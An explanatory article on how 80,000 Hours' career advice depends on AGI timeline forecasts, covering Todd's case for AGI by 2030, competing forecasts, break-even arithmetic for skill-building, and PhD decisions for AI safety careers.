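# 80,000 Hours' career advice and its estimates of when AGI will arrive

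## What 80,000 Hours is and which AGI dates it uses

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill founded it in Oxford in 2011, and it grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. The name refers to the number of hours in a typical career, at 40 hours a week and 50 weeks a year for about 40 years. The organisation publishes a career guide, articles, videos and a podcast. It also runs a job board, advises people one to one and headhunts candidates for roles it considers important.

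80,000 Hours' advisers compare jobs on five factors. Impact is the good the work itself does. Career capital means the skills, connections, credentials and character that raise what a person can achieve later. Personal fit is how well someone is likely to do in a role compared with others who might take it. The remaining factors are job satisfaction and exploration value, which is what a person learns from a job about the paths that might suit them. Career capital and exploration value help mostly in later years, so their worth depends on how many useful years a person expects to have, and therefore on when they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive. 80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016, and in 2025 it made AGI the focus of its own work.

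### What the dates refer to

AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, but more precise definitions vary, and the estimated dates vary with them. In 2025 Todd said that if AGI means reasoning better than almost anyone who has an hour to think, it had more or less arrived. If it means doing almost all remote work better and more cheaply than people, it could take much longer, because companies are slow to deploy new systems. Todd was most interested in AI that can contribute meaningfully to AI research, a capability between these two, because it could speed up the development of later capabilities.

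An AGI timeline is an estimate of when AGI will arrive, best given as probabilities for a range of years. People often quote only the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, but the median doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is. In February 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. A reader who treats 2033 as the predicted date ignores the substantial chance that AGI arrives at least four years earlier, and the even chance that it arrives later, perhaps much later.

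*AI 2027*, a scenario by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, can mislead in the same way because it follows the course of events its writers thought most likely rather than their median forecast. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, pointed out in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* that they expected a superhuman coder about a year and a half later than it appears in the story.

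### Todd's case for AGI by 2030

The estimate behind most of the advice comes from *The Case for AGI by 2030*, an article Todd published in March 2025. It began with the inputs to AI. The computing power that companies use to train their largest models had grown more than fourfold a year since about 2011. Algorithms had improved so that every two years, researchers needed only a tenth of the computing power to get the same performance, a gain of roughly threefold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives a twelvefold yearly increase in "effective compute".

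Over five years that compounds to a factor of about 250,000. Todd himself estimated a factor of 300,000 between GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and the largest model a company could train in 2028, about the same as the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4. GPT-2 could just about stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs, while GPT-4 beat most high-school students at college entrance exams. Training the 2028 model would cost around $10 billion, which Google, Microsoft and Meta could each pay out of a year's profit.

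Besides more computing power, the case rested on training models to reason, which companies had begun doing in 2024. The model attempts a problem with a checkable answer, such as a maths puzzle, and writes out its steps. If the answer is right, the training makes that kind of reasoning more likely. Correct solutions can also serve as training data for the next model, which eases the shortage of good text. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that PhDs in the field can mostly answer and outsiders cannot, GPT-4 did little better than chance. OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason in this way, reached 70% in October 2024, about level with the PhDs. Models that reason reliably also gain from thinking for longer. For example, o1's accuracy on coding problems kept rising as OpenAI let it think for up to 100 times longer than normal.

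Todd then turned to agents, which are reasoning models with a memory and tools that work through many steps towards a goal. Small gains in reliability greatly improve an agent's chance of finishing a long task. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish a 20-step task only about 12% of the time (0.9 to the power of 20), while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish it 82% of the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of the software tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long those tasks take human experts. That length was just under an hour for o1. It had been doubling every seven months, and every four months since 2024. Todd calculated that even at the slower rate, models would manage tasks of several weeks by the end of 2028.

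The 2030 date comes from the other half of the argument, about limits. Another tenfold increase in training after 2028 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. AI chips would by then use about 4% of US electricity, and ten times as many would need 40%. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips, could make five times more of them in its existing plants, but for fifty times more it would have to build a huge number of new factories. Researchers would also run short, because no field can for long keep multiplying its workforce the way OpenAI did, from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025.

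Todd therefore expected growth in these inputs to slow between 2028 and 2032. By then, either AI would earn enough to pay for its next round of training and do enough research to make up for the missing researchers, or progress would slow. He gave the two outcomes roughly even odds, though he said his estimate moved between 30% and 80% from day to day. He thought the yearly chance of AGI would peak around 2027 and fall to perhaps a tenth of its 2025 level by the mid-2030s.

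That last claim depends on how much progress slows, and Todd's 2025 arithmetic appears to overstate the slowdown. He wrote that if computing power and algorithmic efficiency grew by only 50% a year, a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take over 14 years instead of two and a half. But two inputs that each grow by 50% multiply to 2.25-fold growth a year, and at that rate the leap takes under eight years (2.5 × ln 12 ÷ ln 2.25 ≈ 7.7). Todd revised the article in October 2026 as 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, where he wrote that two years of progress might take five to seven, a slowdown similar to the recalculated one. A gentler slowdown makes AGI in the early 2030s more plausible and weakens the claim that it will arrive by 2030 or not for a long time.

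Todd also gave what he thought was the best argument against his view. AI may become superhuman at well-defined tasks but remain poor at long, messy ones, because nobody can check the answers quickly and so reinforcement learning gets little feedback. Most jobs include many messy tasks. If coding is half of a software engineer's work, making it ten times faster does not quite double the engineer's output.

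His main reply is that models keep completing longer tasks, and that METR found similar rates of progress on the messier tasks in its set. This reply is fair but limited, because METR's tasks are still mostly software work with clear goals. By September 2026 the best models could complete tasks of over 16 hours half the time, but for 80% reliability the tasks had to be about three hours long. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded that July, Wiblin said that how far progress on checkable work spills over to uncheckable work was among the biggest open questions in the field. He thought that the AI companies might know more about this than they publish.

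### What other forecasters expected

Todd, who is not an AI researcher, looked for experts to defer to but concluded that each group had different weaknesses. He reviews five of these groups in 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. The superforecasters in the table are people with an unusually good record of predicting political events, and Samotsvety is a team of especially successful superforecasters who had studied AI more closely.

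| Group | Date of forecast | 25% chance of AGI by | Meaning of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies | January 2025 | 2026 | Unclear |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | about 2032 | AI does every task better or more cheaply than people |
| Metaculus users | January 2025 | 2027 (2029 by February 2026) | Four conditions, including robotic skills |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 2047 | As for Metaculus |
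| Samotsvety | 2023 | about 2029 | As for Metaculus |

The dates are two decades apart, partly because the superforecasters answered before ChatGPT existed and partly because the forecasts define AGI differently. The rest of the gap is harder to explain. Company leaders see the next generation of systems before anyone else, but they also have products to sell. The researchers contradicted themselves by giving even odds that AI would do every task by 2047 but only a 20% chance that it would automate every occupation by 2079. Metaculus users seem unusually interested in AI.

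Todd thought AGI before 2030 was a realistic possibility that expert opinion could neither confirm nor rule out. He argued that if 30% of experts say a plane will explode, the other 70% disagreeing is not a good reason to board it. This comparison suggests that he needs a probability high enough to act on, so it matters little whether the median forecast is 2031 or 2040.

The disagreement continues. In June 2026, LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys, gave a median AGI date of 2050 (Lee, 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*). LEAP uses a strict definition, which requires AI to outperform the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the human cost.

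There is reason to discount the later dates somewhat. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of results and found that nearly all had been too slow, including his own. Only the company leaders had been too optimistic, and their error was slight. Todd had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Over 1,000 AI researchers had forecast when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

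Forecasters' biggest errors were in maths and coding, where answers are easy to check. Most were right that AI would have little visible effect on GDP or employment by now. This record is strong evidence against slow forecasts for work that is easy to check, but weaker evidence against slow forecasts for AGI in the full sense.

### From "by 2030" to "within the next decade"

Early in 2026, 80,000 Hours changed the date in its own strategy. *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* used the wording "AGI by 2030" through January 2026, and then "within the next decade". The organisation explained in a note that it still found AGI by 2030 plausible, but now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030. The probability of AGI arriving is below 50% for each period, but may well be above 50% for the two combined. For example, 35% for the earlier period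 and 40% for the later one would fit the note and give a 75% chance of AGI by 2035.

The change followed a period of pessimism about AI. Wiblin recalled that in October 2025, agents were too unreliable for most uses and the public saw GPT-5 as a flop. By the time 80,000 Hours adopted its new wording, opinion was already becoming more optimistic again because coding agents had started to work well in December. Wiblin's own timelines shortened by about a year over the first half of 2026.

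Other pages on the site kept the old date. In July 2026, the primer to 80,000 Hours' AGI careers guide, *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do*, still had a section on why AGI could be here by 2030 and included the claim that AGI would come within five years or progress would slow significantly. This does not strictly contradict the strategy note, because Todd claims in the primer only that the chance of an AI-driven technological explosion before 2030 is "high enough to act on". But someone who read only the primer would still expect AGI earlier than someone who read only the strategy note.

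### Three scenarios, and the evidence of late 2026

By 2026 Todd had replaced his two outcomes with three, which he described on the 80,000 Hours podcast in May, when his book of career advice came out. He based them on automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research and engineering needed to build better AI systems. He estimated that each large company could run the equivalent of about 10 million automated researchers on its existing chips. Progress that would otherwise take five years might then take one.

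In the fast scenario, the AI companies are right, automated research arrives within a couple of years, and AGI follows by about 2030. In the medium scenario, the companies have underestimated the bottlenecks, and automated research doesn't arrive until the early 2030s. In the long scenario, current methods stop yielding gains, more computing power becomes too expensive, and progress plateaus, possibly for several decades.

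In his October revision of the 2030 article, Todd gave rough probabilities of 40% for the fast scenario, 30% for the medium one (before 2036) and 30% for everything else, assuming no major pause. In the strategy note, by contrast, AGI is more likely to arrive in the early 2030s than in the years before. The difference matters little, because Todd wrote that each number could move by 25 percentage points depending on the day, and both versions put the chance of AGI by 2035 at around one half or higher.

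Evidence from November 2026 favours the fast scenario. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have been surprising. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their own forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They now think a "superhuman AI researcher", a system good enough for a company to prefer it to the best human research team, will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. Previously, even the most bullish of them had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

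METR's estimate came out after Todd had settled on his 40%. His October revision already included OpenAI's statement that its most powerful internal model can do the work of a human intern, which is still well short of replacing a research team. 80,000 Hours also noted in the revision that AI was still worse at messy tasks that lack clear criteria for success.

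## How an AGI date changes the value of building skills first

Career capital and exploration bring their benefits later, so people with fewer useful years ahead should give both less weight. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Todd said people with a short planning horizon should lean towards whatever does the most good in the next couple of years. In a conventional 40-year career, someone can spend 10 or 20 years building career capital and see the benefits in their fifties, but that is a poor plan if the most important decisions about AI will be over by then.

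### Why the horizon runs past AGI

Todd thinks the horizon should be the years in which a person can do the most good, not the time left until AGI. For someone working on AI, the years that count probably include those just after AGI arrives as well as those just before. If the transition is slow, there could be useful work for another 10 or 15 years.

In the 80,000 Hours primer, Todd wrote that AGI might arrive in three to five years, and that unusually good chances to help would probably continue for one to ten years after that, while AI improves rapidly and comes into use. Adding the two gives a planning horizon of 4 to 15 years. He also told readers to prepare for the possibility that AGI doesn't arrive and that valuable opportunities remain after 2040.

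Most of that range comes from uncertainty about how long human work will still matter after AGI, which moves the horizon by nine years, compared with only two for the AGI date. The advice therefore depends heavily on a guess that people will still have important work to do after AGI. Todd expects the most pivotal moments to come when companies or governments first deploy systems powerful enough to lock in certain futures. He also expects people to have far more leverage by then, because they will be able to direct hundreds of AI workers. If he is wrong, and human effort stops mattering as soon as AGI arrives, the horizon shrinks to three to five years.

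By May 2026 Todd was recommending that everyone plan at least 5 or 10 years ahead. He mentioned that the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra had put the expected length of a new marriage at 10 years, by averaging over the different dates when the world might become too strange to plan for. Todd thought 10 years was a little long for career planning.

### When a year of training pays for itself

In the primer, Todd wrote that spending a year to become 30% more productive or influential is "probably a good deal". In the May interview, he said that someone who spends a year becoming 20% more productive will make up for that year after "roughly four or five years", so the year is worth spending even with a five-year horizon.

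Suppose a person does one unit of good a year and has H years in which to work. Working throughout produces H units. If they spend the first year training, they do no good that year but do a fraction g more in each later year, for a total of (1 + g)(H − 1). Training first does more good when H is greater than 1 + 1/g, which is 6 years for a 20% gain and about 4.3 years for a 30% gain.

| Horizon in years | Work throughout | Train, then work 20% better | Train, then work 30% better | Gain needed to break even |
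|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 33% |
| 5 | 5 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 25% |
| 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 20% |
| 10 | 10 | 10.8 | 11.7 | 11% |
| 15 | 15 | 16.8 | 18.2 | 7% |
| 40 | 40 | 46.8 | 50.7 | 3% |

Over five years, a 20% gain doesn't quite make up for a year spent training, because the four remaining years are worth only 4.8 years of work without the training. Todd seems to have counted the five years from the end of the training, which makes six years in total, and over six years a 20% gain breaks even. The error is small, and he added that many people can gain more than 20%, for example by retraining in machine learning or moving into policy. Over four years, the short end of the primer's range, even a 30% gain falls just short.

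The table leaves out two things that can matter more than a change of a year or so in the AGI date. One is that people may do some good while they train. Someone who has half their normal impact during a year of training loses only half a year's impact, so a 20% gain in later impact makes up for the loss after 3.5 years instead of 6.

People also improve on the job. Todd's 30% in the primer is a gain "relative to whatever else you would have done", and he wrote there that a job in the field is often the best way to build career capital as well as to have an impact soon. If training would make someone 30% better and a year in the job would make them 10% better, the advantage of training is 20 percentage points, and the threshold rises from 4.3 years to 6. If the job would make them 25% better, the advantage is only 5 points and the threshold is 21 years. The condition becomes H > 1 + (1 −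 a)/(g − b), where a is the share of normal impact kept during training and b is the gain from a year on the job.

The advantage from building skills first must also last long enough to make up for the time spent training. If a year of training makes someone 20% more productive, but people who went straight to work catch up after three years, the extra output adds up to only 0.6 of a year's work, however far away AGI is.

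### Averaging over short and long horizons

Nobody knows their horizon, so it is useful to average the effect of training over the possible ones. For example, suppose the horizon has a 30% chance of being 4 years, a 40% chance of being 8 and a 30% chance of being 20, and a year of training raises the value of each later year's work by 20%. Compared with working throughout, training loses 0.4 of a year's work over 4 years, gains 0.4 over 8 and gains 2.8 over 20. The average gain is about 0.9 of a year's work, although there is a 30% chance that training is the wrong choice.

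In this simple model, payoffs rise linearly with the horizon, so the result depends only on the average horizon, which is 10.4 years, compared with a median of 8. A modest chance of a very long horizon makes the average much higher but hardly affects the median, so people who plan around a median date tend to undervalue training.

### The argument that early work counts for more

This calculation treats a year of work in 2027 as equal to one in 2040. Many people concerned about AI think the earlier year is worth much more, and Todd set out their argument on the 80,000 Hours podcast in May 2026. If AGI comes soon, the world will be least prepared and few people will be working on the risks, so each can make a bigger difference. On this view, people should act as if timelines are short. If AGI turns out to be further off, they can find something else to do, probably without having lost too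 many other options.

In this illustration, training first is the better choice unless work in the 4-year case counts more than about eight times as much. Without any weighting, a year of training gives up one year of work and gains the equivalent of 1.9 years on average. If work in the 4-year case counts five times as much, training is still better, with a gain of 2.6 and a loss of 2.2. At ten times, it is slightly worse, with a gain of 3.5 and a loss of 3.7.

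It is hard to know whether the true factor is that large. For a rough calculation in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023), Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, assumed that work before AGI is equally valuable in any year. Todd replied in a 2023 comment that the AI safety community was probably growing by more than 40% a year, and would probably still be growing by 10–20% a year when the danger arrived. All else equal, he thought, a year of labour could be worth 3 to 10 times as much as one ten years later. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so 100 people working for one year achieve much less than 10 people working for ten. He suggested that someone who gave equal odds to short, medium and long timelines might put 70% of their effort into the short case.

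These figures raise a problem for Todd's own 20% rule. If leverage falls threefold over ten years, a 20% gain needs a horizon of about nine years to make up for the year given up. If leverage falls tenfold, the gain never makes up for it, because even an endless career would recover less than 0.8 of that year's value. A 30% gain would need a horizon of 5.5 years in the first case and 9.6 in the second.

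Lawsen answered that some work becomes more valuable as AGI approaches, because researchers will better understand the systems they are trying to make safe, and experienced people can achieve more when they have many juniors to direct. He added that work after AGI will probably still be worth something. Todd agreed that he should have mentioned the reasons work could gain value, and he had already said that the size of all these effects was hard to estimate.

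*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a Forethought research note by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, compares worlds in which AI research is fully automated by 2027, 2035 and 2045. MacAskill and Taylor, who call the note rough, agree that early scenarios are more neglected and more dangerous. But later ones give people time to build up money, staff and understanding, and the future may also be worth more if society has longer to deal with other problems, such as extreme concentration of power.

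MacAskill and Taylor estimate that, if humanity avoids an AI takeover, the future is worth 30–50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the later scenario would therefore need to cut it by about 1.5 points in the earlier one to do clearly more good there. They find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately could do this. For funders, they favour focusing on somewhat longer timelines, because large sums are hard to spend well quickly. If they are right, the extra value of early work depends on who does it, which is a reason not to advise everyone to act as if timelines are short.

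### The year of peak impact

The case for aiming later is that people's abilities can grow a lot. On the podcast, Todd guessed that someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. A student who has just started college may not have graduated if AGI arrives in 2029, so it could be better for that student to gamble on a later date, despite the risk of being too late.

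Todd combined the two views by picturing a curve of rising ability and a curve of falling leverage, and said a person has the most impact in the year when the two "cross". This picture is helpful but not quite right, because ability and leverage have no common unit. Impact in a given year is ability multiplied by leverage, so it peaks in the year when that product is largest. The invented figures below compare a graduate with an established official.

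| Year | Leverage | Graduate's ability | Graduate's impact | Official's ability | Official's impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 14 | 11 | 77 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 20 | 12 | 60 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 12 | 36 |
| 8 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 12 | 24 |

The graduate's impact, the product of ability and leverage, peaks in year 4, and the official's peaks in year 0. On a graph, the graduate's ability crosses leverage at about year 4.5. Doubling the scale for ability would move the crossing to year 3, but impact would still peak in year 4. The general rule is to keep building ability for as long as it grows proportionally faster than leverage falls. Todd similarly concluded that younger people should mostly aim at somewhat later scenarios, while established people can concentrate on earlier ones.

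The table still assumes that the opportunity to help will exist every year. If there is a 15% chance each year that it disappears permanently, the graduate's expected impact stays near 10 for the first four years and then falls. At 20% a year, the peak moves to year 0. Todd's October 2026 estimate of a 40% chance of AGI by about 2030 works out to roughly 12% a year, and he expects opportunities to help to continue after AGI. On his numbers, this graduate should therefore build skills first, but a somewhat earlier AGI date would reverse that.

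The value of training early depends on how someone's impact is spread over time, as well as on when it peaks. If nearly all of their impact will fall within a short critical period, they lose very little by spending an earlier year on training, and even a 5% gain is worth having. If their impact is spread evenly, the break-even formula applies. Todd has described the horizon both as the time until a person's impact is greatest and as a whole period over which to maximise it. The case for training is much stronger under the first description.

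### Measured inputs and guesses

The arithmetic is exact, but few of its inputs were measured. The best-supported input is the growth rate of the communities doing the work. MacAskill and Taylor cite historical growth of 10–25% a year for effective altruism, though Todd called his 40% for AI safety only probable. AGI dates are forecasts, which have the mixed record already described. Todd offers the 20% and 30% gains as examples and cites no study comparing people who trained with similar people who went straight to work. The 10- to 100-fold growth in ability, the decline in leverage and the number of useful years after AGI are all guesses.

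How much a person's ability grows can almost alone determine whether they should build skills first. In *Planning 80,000 hours at the plausible end of the world*, a first-year university student compares rushing into AI safety research with staying in education to build foundations. The student assumes, with numbers they say are made up, that rushing achieves 5 units of impact if timelines are short and 2 if they are medium, while building foundations achieves 0 if they are short and 50 if they are medium. Building foundations is then better unless the student is more than about 91% sure that timelines are short. If the 50 were 10, that threshold would fall to about 62%.

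### Planning over a wide range of dates

If the inputs are this uncertain, it makes little sense to change plans often in response to new forecasts. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, made this complaint about people working on AI risk in *Enough about AI timelines* (2025). PauseAI US campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI. Elmore had seen people drop promising projects that might not peak until 2029, then spend months looking for something faster that turned out to be worse. They treated the median date as a deadline, although AGI may well arrive later and a project can do good before it peaks.

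Todd replied the next day and largely agreed. He thought timelines had shortened enough between 2022 and 2024 for many people to reassess their plans, but that nobody should adjust their plans month by month. He wrote that many people should be on paths that build their influence into the 2030s, even at the risk of being too late, because they might become about ten times as influential. Elmore then said that individual career planning was among the better reasons to follow timelines and that the complaint was mainly about how people choose projects and policies.

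The break-even formula supports Todd's distinction between large and small shifts. When the horizon falls from 15 years to 14, the gain needed to justify a year of training rises only from 7.1% to 7.7%. When it falls from five years to four, the required gain rises from 25% to 33%. A one-year update therefore matters to people whose horizon is already short, but almost everyone else can safely ignore it.

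Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, makes the fullest case for long projects in *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026). He argues that experts disagree too much for anyone to commit to either short or long timelines, and that people should plan for the whole range. His median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% chance that it takes between 3 and 100 years. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that doubles the pace of scientific progress.

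Ord's example is a book, which needs about five years to be planned, written, published and read widely enough to matter. He used to think it was too late to start another, but he gives transformative AI only about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so the project keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Earlier dates would lower that figure. Ord reports a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, with a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. On that forecast, a book that had to appear before such AI would lose more than half its value.

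In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Wiblin, Ord said that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value to the risk of being late, but would still easily be the better choice if it would otherwise do 10 times as much good as the alternative. Someone who spends years on work that AI then makes pointless will regret it, but that doesn't make it a bad decision at the time. Ord grants that work on AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of being late. He guesses that if someone's best option before considering AI timelines takes 5 to 10 years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after considering them.

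One reader of the forum version of *Broad Timelines* accepted the wide range of dates but still thought most people should focus on the near end. They put the chance of fully automated AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five, and argued that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AGI comes late, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if it comes early. This is a good reason to prefer the short-term project when two options are otherwise close, but a weaker reason to give up an option that could do ten times as much good. Ord recommends that people with such an option specialise. People who can achieve something now should carry on, and those with a rare chance to build an institution or rise to influence over a decade should take it, so long as the field covers both early and late dates.

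## What the advice says about degrees and entering AI safety work

In the 80,000 Hours primer, Todd wrote that, other things equal, people under 24 should mostly build career capital and people over 30 should mostly use their existing skills right away. Those between 25 and 30 could do either. Age stands in for experience here, so a 40-year-old who has to retrain from scratch gets much the same advice as a new graduate. Todd added that the choice depends a lot on each person's opportunities.

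### Advice for each career stage

80,000 Hours advises people with some work experience to spend 20 to 200 hours reading about AI and talking to people in the field, then apply to organisations that could use their skills. Todd thinks this can be enough, even though 200 hours is only five weeks of full-time work, because few people have much expertise in advanced AI yet. Applicants who get a job should try to excel in it and reconsider their options after a year or two. Those who aren't hired should ask people in the field how to improve their chances over the next 3 to 12 months.

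People at the start of their careers should often try a round of applications too, because some can get an entry-level job or a fellowship straight away. Most will first need at least one to three years to gain skills. Todd lists skills including machine learning engineering, information security, policy, communications and entrepreneurship. He chose them partly because they should keep people employable as AI automates more work. People can learn many of them outside AI safety, and he thinks two years of excellent work elsewhere is probably better than four years of mediocre work on something directly related.

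Todd lists finishing college and taking a machine learning master's among the detours that can be worthwhile. *AI safety technical research*, 80,000 Hours' current review of that career, recommends a research master's for people who hope to go on to a PhD, and warns that most machine learning master's degrees mainly prepare students for industry. It considers an engineering job the best training for people who want to be engineers.

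Todd is more doubtful about very long training. In a May 2026 Vox interview, *How to make the most important choice of your life*, he said that going to medical school had become "a lot more risky" over the past decade or two. He argued that shorter plans make more sense than a decade of training if the world will be less predictable in ten years.

He was not predicting that AI will soon replace doctors. On the 80,000 Hours podcast that month, he used radiologists as an example of workers who remain in demand even though AI reads images well, because reading images takes up only about a third of their time. The risk he described is also much greater for new students than for someone a year from qualifying, who would give up only one more year.

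Todd wants everyone to have a backup plan in case AGI arrives much later or never, or to take steps that leave them in a reasonable position either way. He thinks five years spent learning about AI probably won't set people back, because AI will be important even without AGI and most people can return to their previous path. This is more plausible for a software engineer than for someone who leaves a profession with fixed stages of training.

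### How the PhD advice has changed

A PhD is harder to advise on than a master's or medical school. It takes four to six years, which could fill the short end of Todd's planning horizon, but some of the best research jobs require one. *AI Safety researcher career review*, which Todd posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2021, described a machine learning PhD at a good school as the usual first step, because academic centres and DeepMind offered a large share of the best positions and were likely to require a PhD for research roles. People who preferred engineering could take a master's or train in industry.

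None of the three people profiled in *AI safety researcher career review* entered the field by finishing a PhD. Daniel Ziegler dropped out of a machine learning PhD at Stanford that might have taken six years, prepared for six weeks for an interview at OpenAI and got the job. Ziegler thought many others could do the same, but anyone who gets into a Stanford PhD programme is already well prepared before those six weeks. Catherine Olsson also went from a PhD programme to OpenAI, and Chris Olah got an internship at Google Brain without any degree.

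One commenter asked 80,000 Hours to say more about other options and the opportunity cost of a PhD, given plausible AI timelines. The organisation had already been promoting quicker routes for years. Its *Topic archive* includes Olsson's November 2018 guide to entering AI safety as a machine learning engineer, published when the organisation expected AGI much later than it does now. Short timelines therefore can't be the original reason it recommended these routes.

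The current review replaced the 2021 advice in July 2023. According to 80,000 Hours, most jobs in technical AI safety don't need a PhD, but a PhD is "practically the default" for research leads, who choose projects and manage teams. People can also start as research contributors and become research leads later.

In August 2026 the review still had a section arguing that the choice doesn't depend much on timelines, because differences in fit and in the available jobs usually matter more than a delay. The section gives the end of the 2030s as a plausible date for transformative AI, which is later than 80,000 Hours now expects AGI. It also puts the delay at five or more years, although the review says elsewhere that applicants may need a year or two as research assistants to get in, which makes the whole route five to eight years.

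### Lawsen's calculation

In a March 2023 post, Lawsen gave his own views, though he guessed that most of his colleagues held similar ones. He started from a Metaculus forecast whose median date for AGI was July 2027. Metaculus users gave a 41% chance that AGI would arrive after January 2029, six years away, and a 9% chance that AI had already met the question's conditions. Excluding that 9%, the chance of having more than six years was 41/91, or 45%.

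Lawsen concluded from these numbers that a six-year delay would leave a career with 45% of its value. The delay would be worthwhile if it multiplied a person's later impact by more than 91/41, or about 2.2. This assumes that the forecast is right, that work after AGI is worth nothing and that the student does nothing useful for six years. Lawsen thought it very unlikely that work after AGI would be worth nothing, and rejected the other two assumptions.

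The calculation also makes a PhD look worse than the forecast implies. The 45% is the chance that the student finishes before AGI, not the share of working years that remains. People who skip the PhD also lose most of their career if AGI comes early. If we interpolate between the dates Lawsen quoted and count no work after 2050, someone who started work in 2023 could expect about ten years before AGI, and someone who started in 2029 could expect five or six. The later start therefore leaves 55–60% of the working years, so the PhD needs to multiply later impact by only about 1.7 or 1.8 to make up for the delay.

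PhD students also do useful work. Lawsen thought a PhD was usually more like an entry-level research job than more years of school, although American programmes often begin with a year or two of classes. One of his examples was a recent paper by Collin Burns, then a second-year PhD student. If a student's research is worth half as much as the work they would have done in a job, the required multiplier falls to about 1.4. And if a career requires a PhD, skipping it means entering a different career, which may be better or worse, rather than starting the same one six years sooner.

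Lawsen told readers not to trust the Metaculus figures, because nobody can forecast AGI reliably. More uncertainty should flatten the distribution, which makes planning around a single year even less sensible. He acknowledged that a flatter distribution may also put more weight on very early dates, when a delay would do the most harm.

Todd's October 2026 probabilities of AGI, 40% by about 2030 and another 30% before 2036, give almost the same answer as the 2023 forecast. If that 30% is spread evenly over 2031–2035, there is a 48% chance that AGI arrives after 2032, and Lawsen's method gives a multiplier of 2.1. The match is partly a coincidence, because the 2023 question seems to have used an easier test for AGI, which the question's users thought AI might already have passed.

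### Should shorter timelines mean fewer PhDs?

One commenter agreed with Lawsen about fit and uncertainty but still thought that shorter timelines should raise the "personal fit bar" for PhDs, so that fewer people do them. They worried that the post would push more people into PhDs. Lawsen replied that fit changes the value of a PhD far more than timelines do. He also doubted that a community should decide how many of its members should do PhDs and then allocate people accordingly.

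Both could be right. Suppose a PhD would make one person's later work ten times as valuable, a second person's 1.7 times as valuable and a third's only half as valuable. If earlier AGI dates raise the multiplier needed to justify a PhD from 1.4 to 2, the first person should still do one and the third still shouldn't, but the second should now take a job. Fewer people do PhDs, although most people's decisions stay the same.

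Todd agreed that moving the median AGI forecast from 25 years away to 20 would hardly affect the decision, but objected that the right emphasis on career capital could be quite sensitive to the chance of AGI within ten years. He now puts that chance at about 70%. Lawsen pointed out that dropping out of a PhD is easier than getting into one, so a student can respond if AGI starts to look closer. Being able to leave helps little if the warning comes only when AGI arrives.

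A former PhD student in Germany makes a broader case in *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*. The writer argues that academics lack the computing power and model access for much research on the most advanced systems, and often don't know which problems are urgent inside AI companies. The writer adds that most papers have no effect outside academia, feedback is slow and many students become unhappy. These would be reasons against a PhD even if AGI were 50 years away. Only the warning about being locked in for three to seven years depends much on when AGI arrives.

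The writer later called access to computing power a "medium-sized" problem. Academics can test ideas on smaller models, and some subjects, such as interpretability (the study of how models work internally), don't require training a very large model.

The writer also accepts that a PhD gives people freedom to develop research judgement, and that decent programmes are often easier to get into than AI safety organisations. A commenter promoting a doctoral programme added that PhD funding is the easiest research funding to get for people who don't already have a PhD. Someone with an offer from a good research team therefore has much less reason to do a PhD than someone who has applied for such jobs and been rejected.

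### The three-month route

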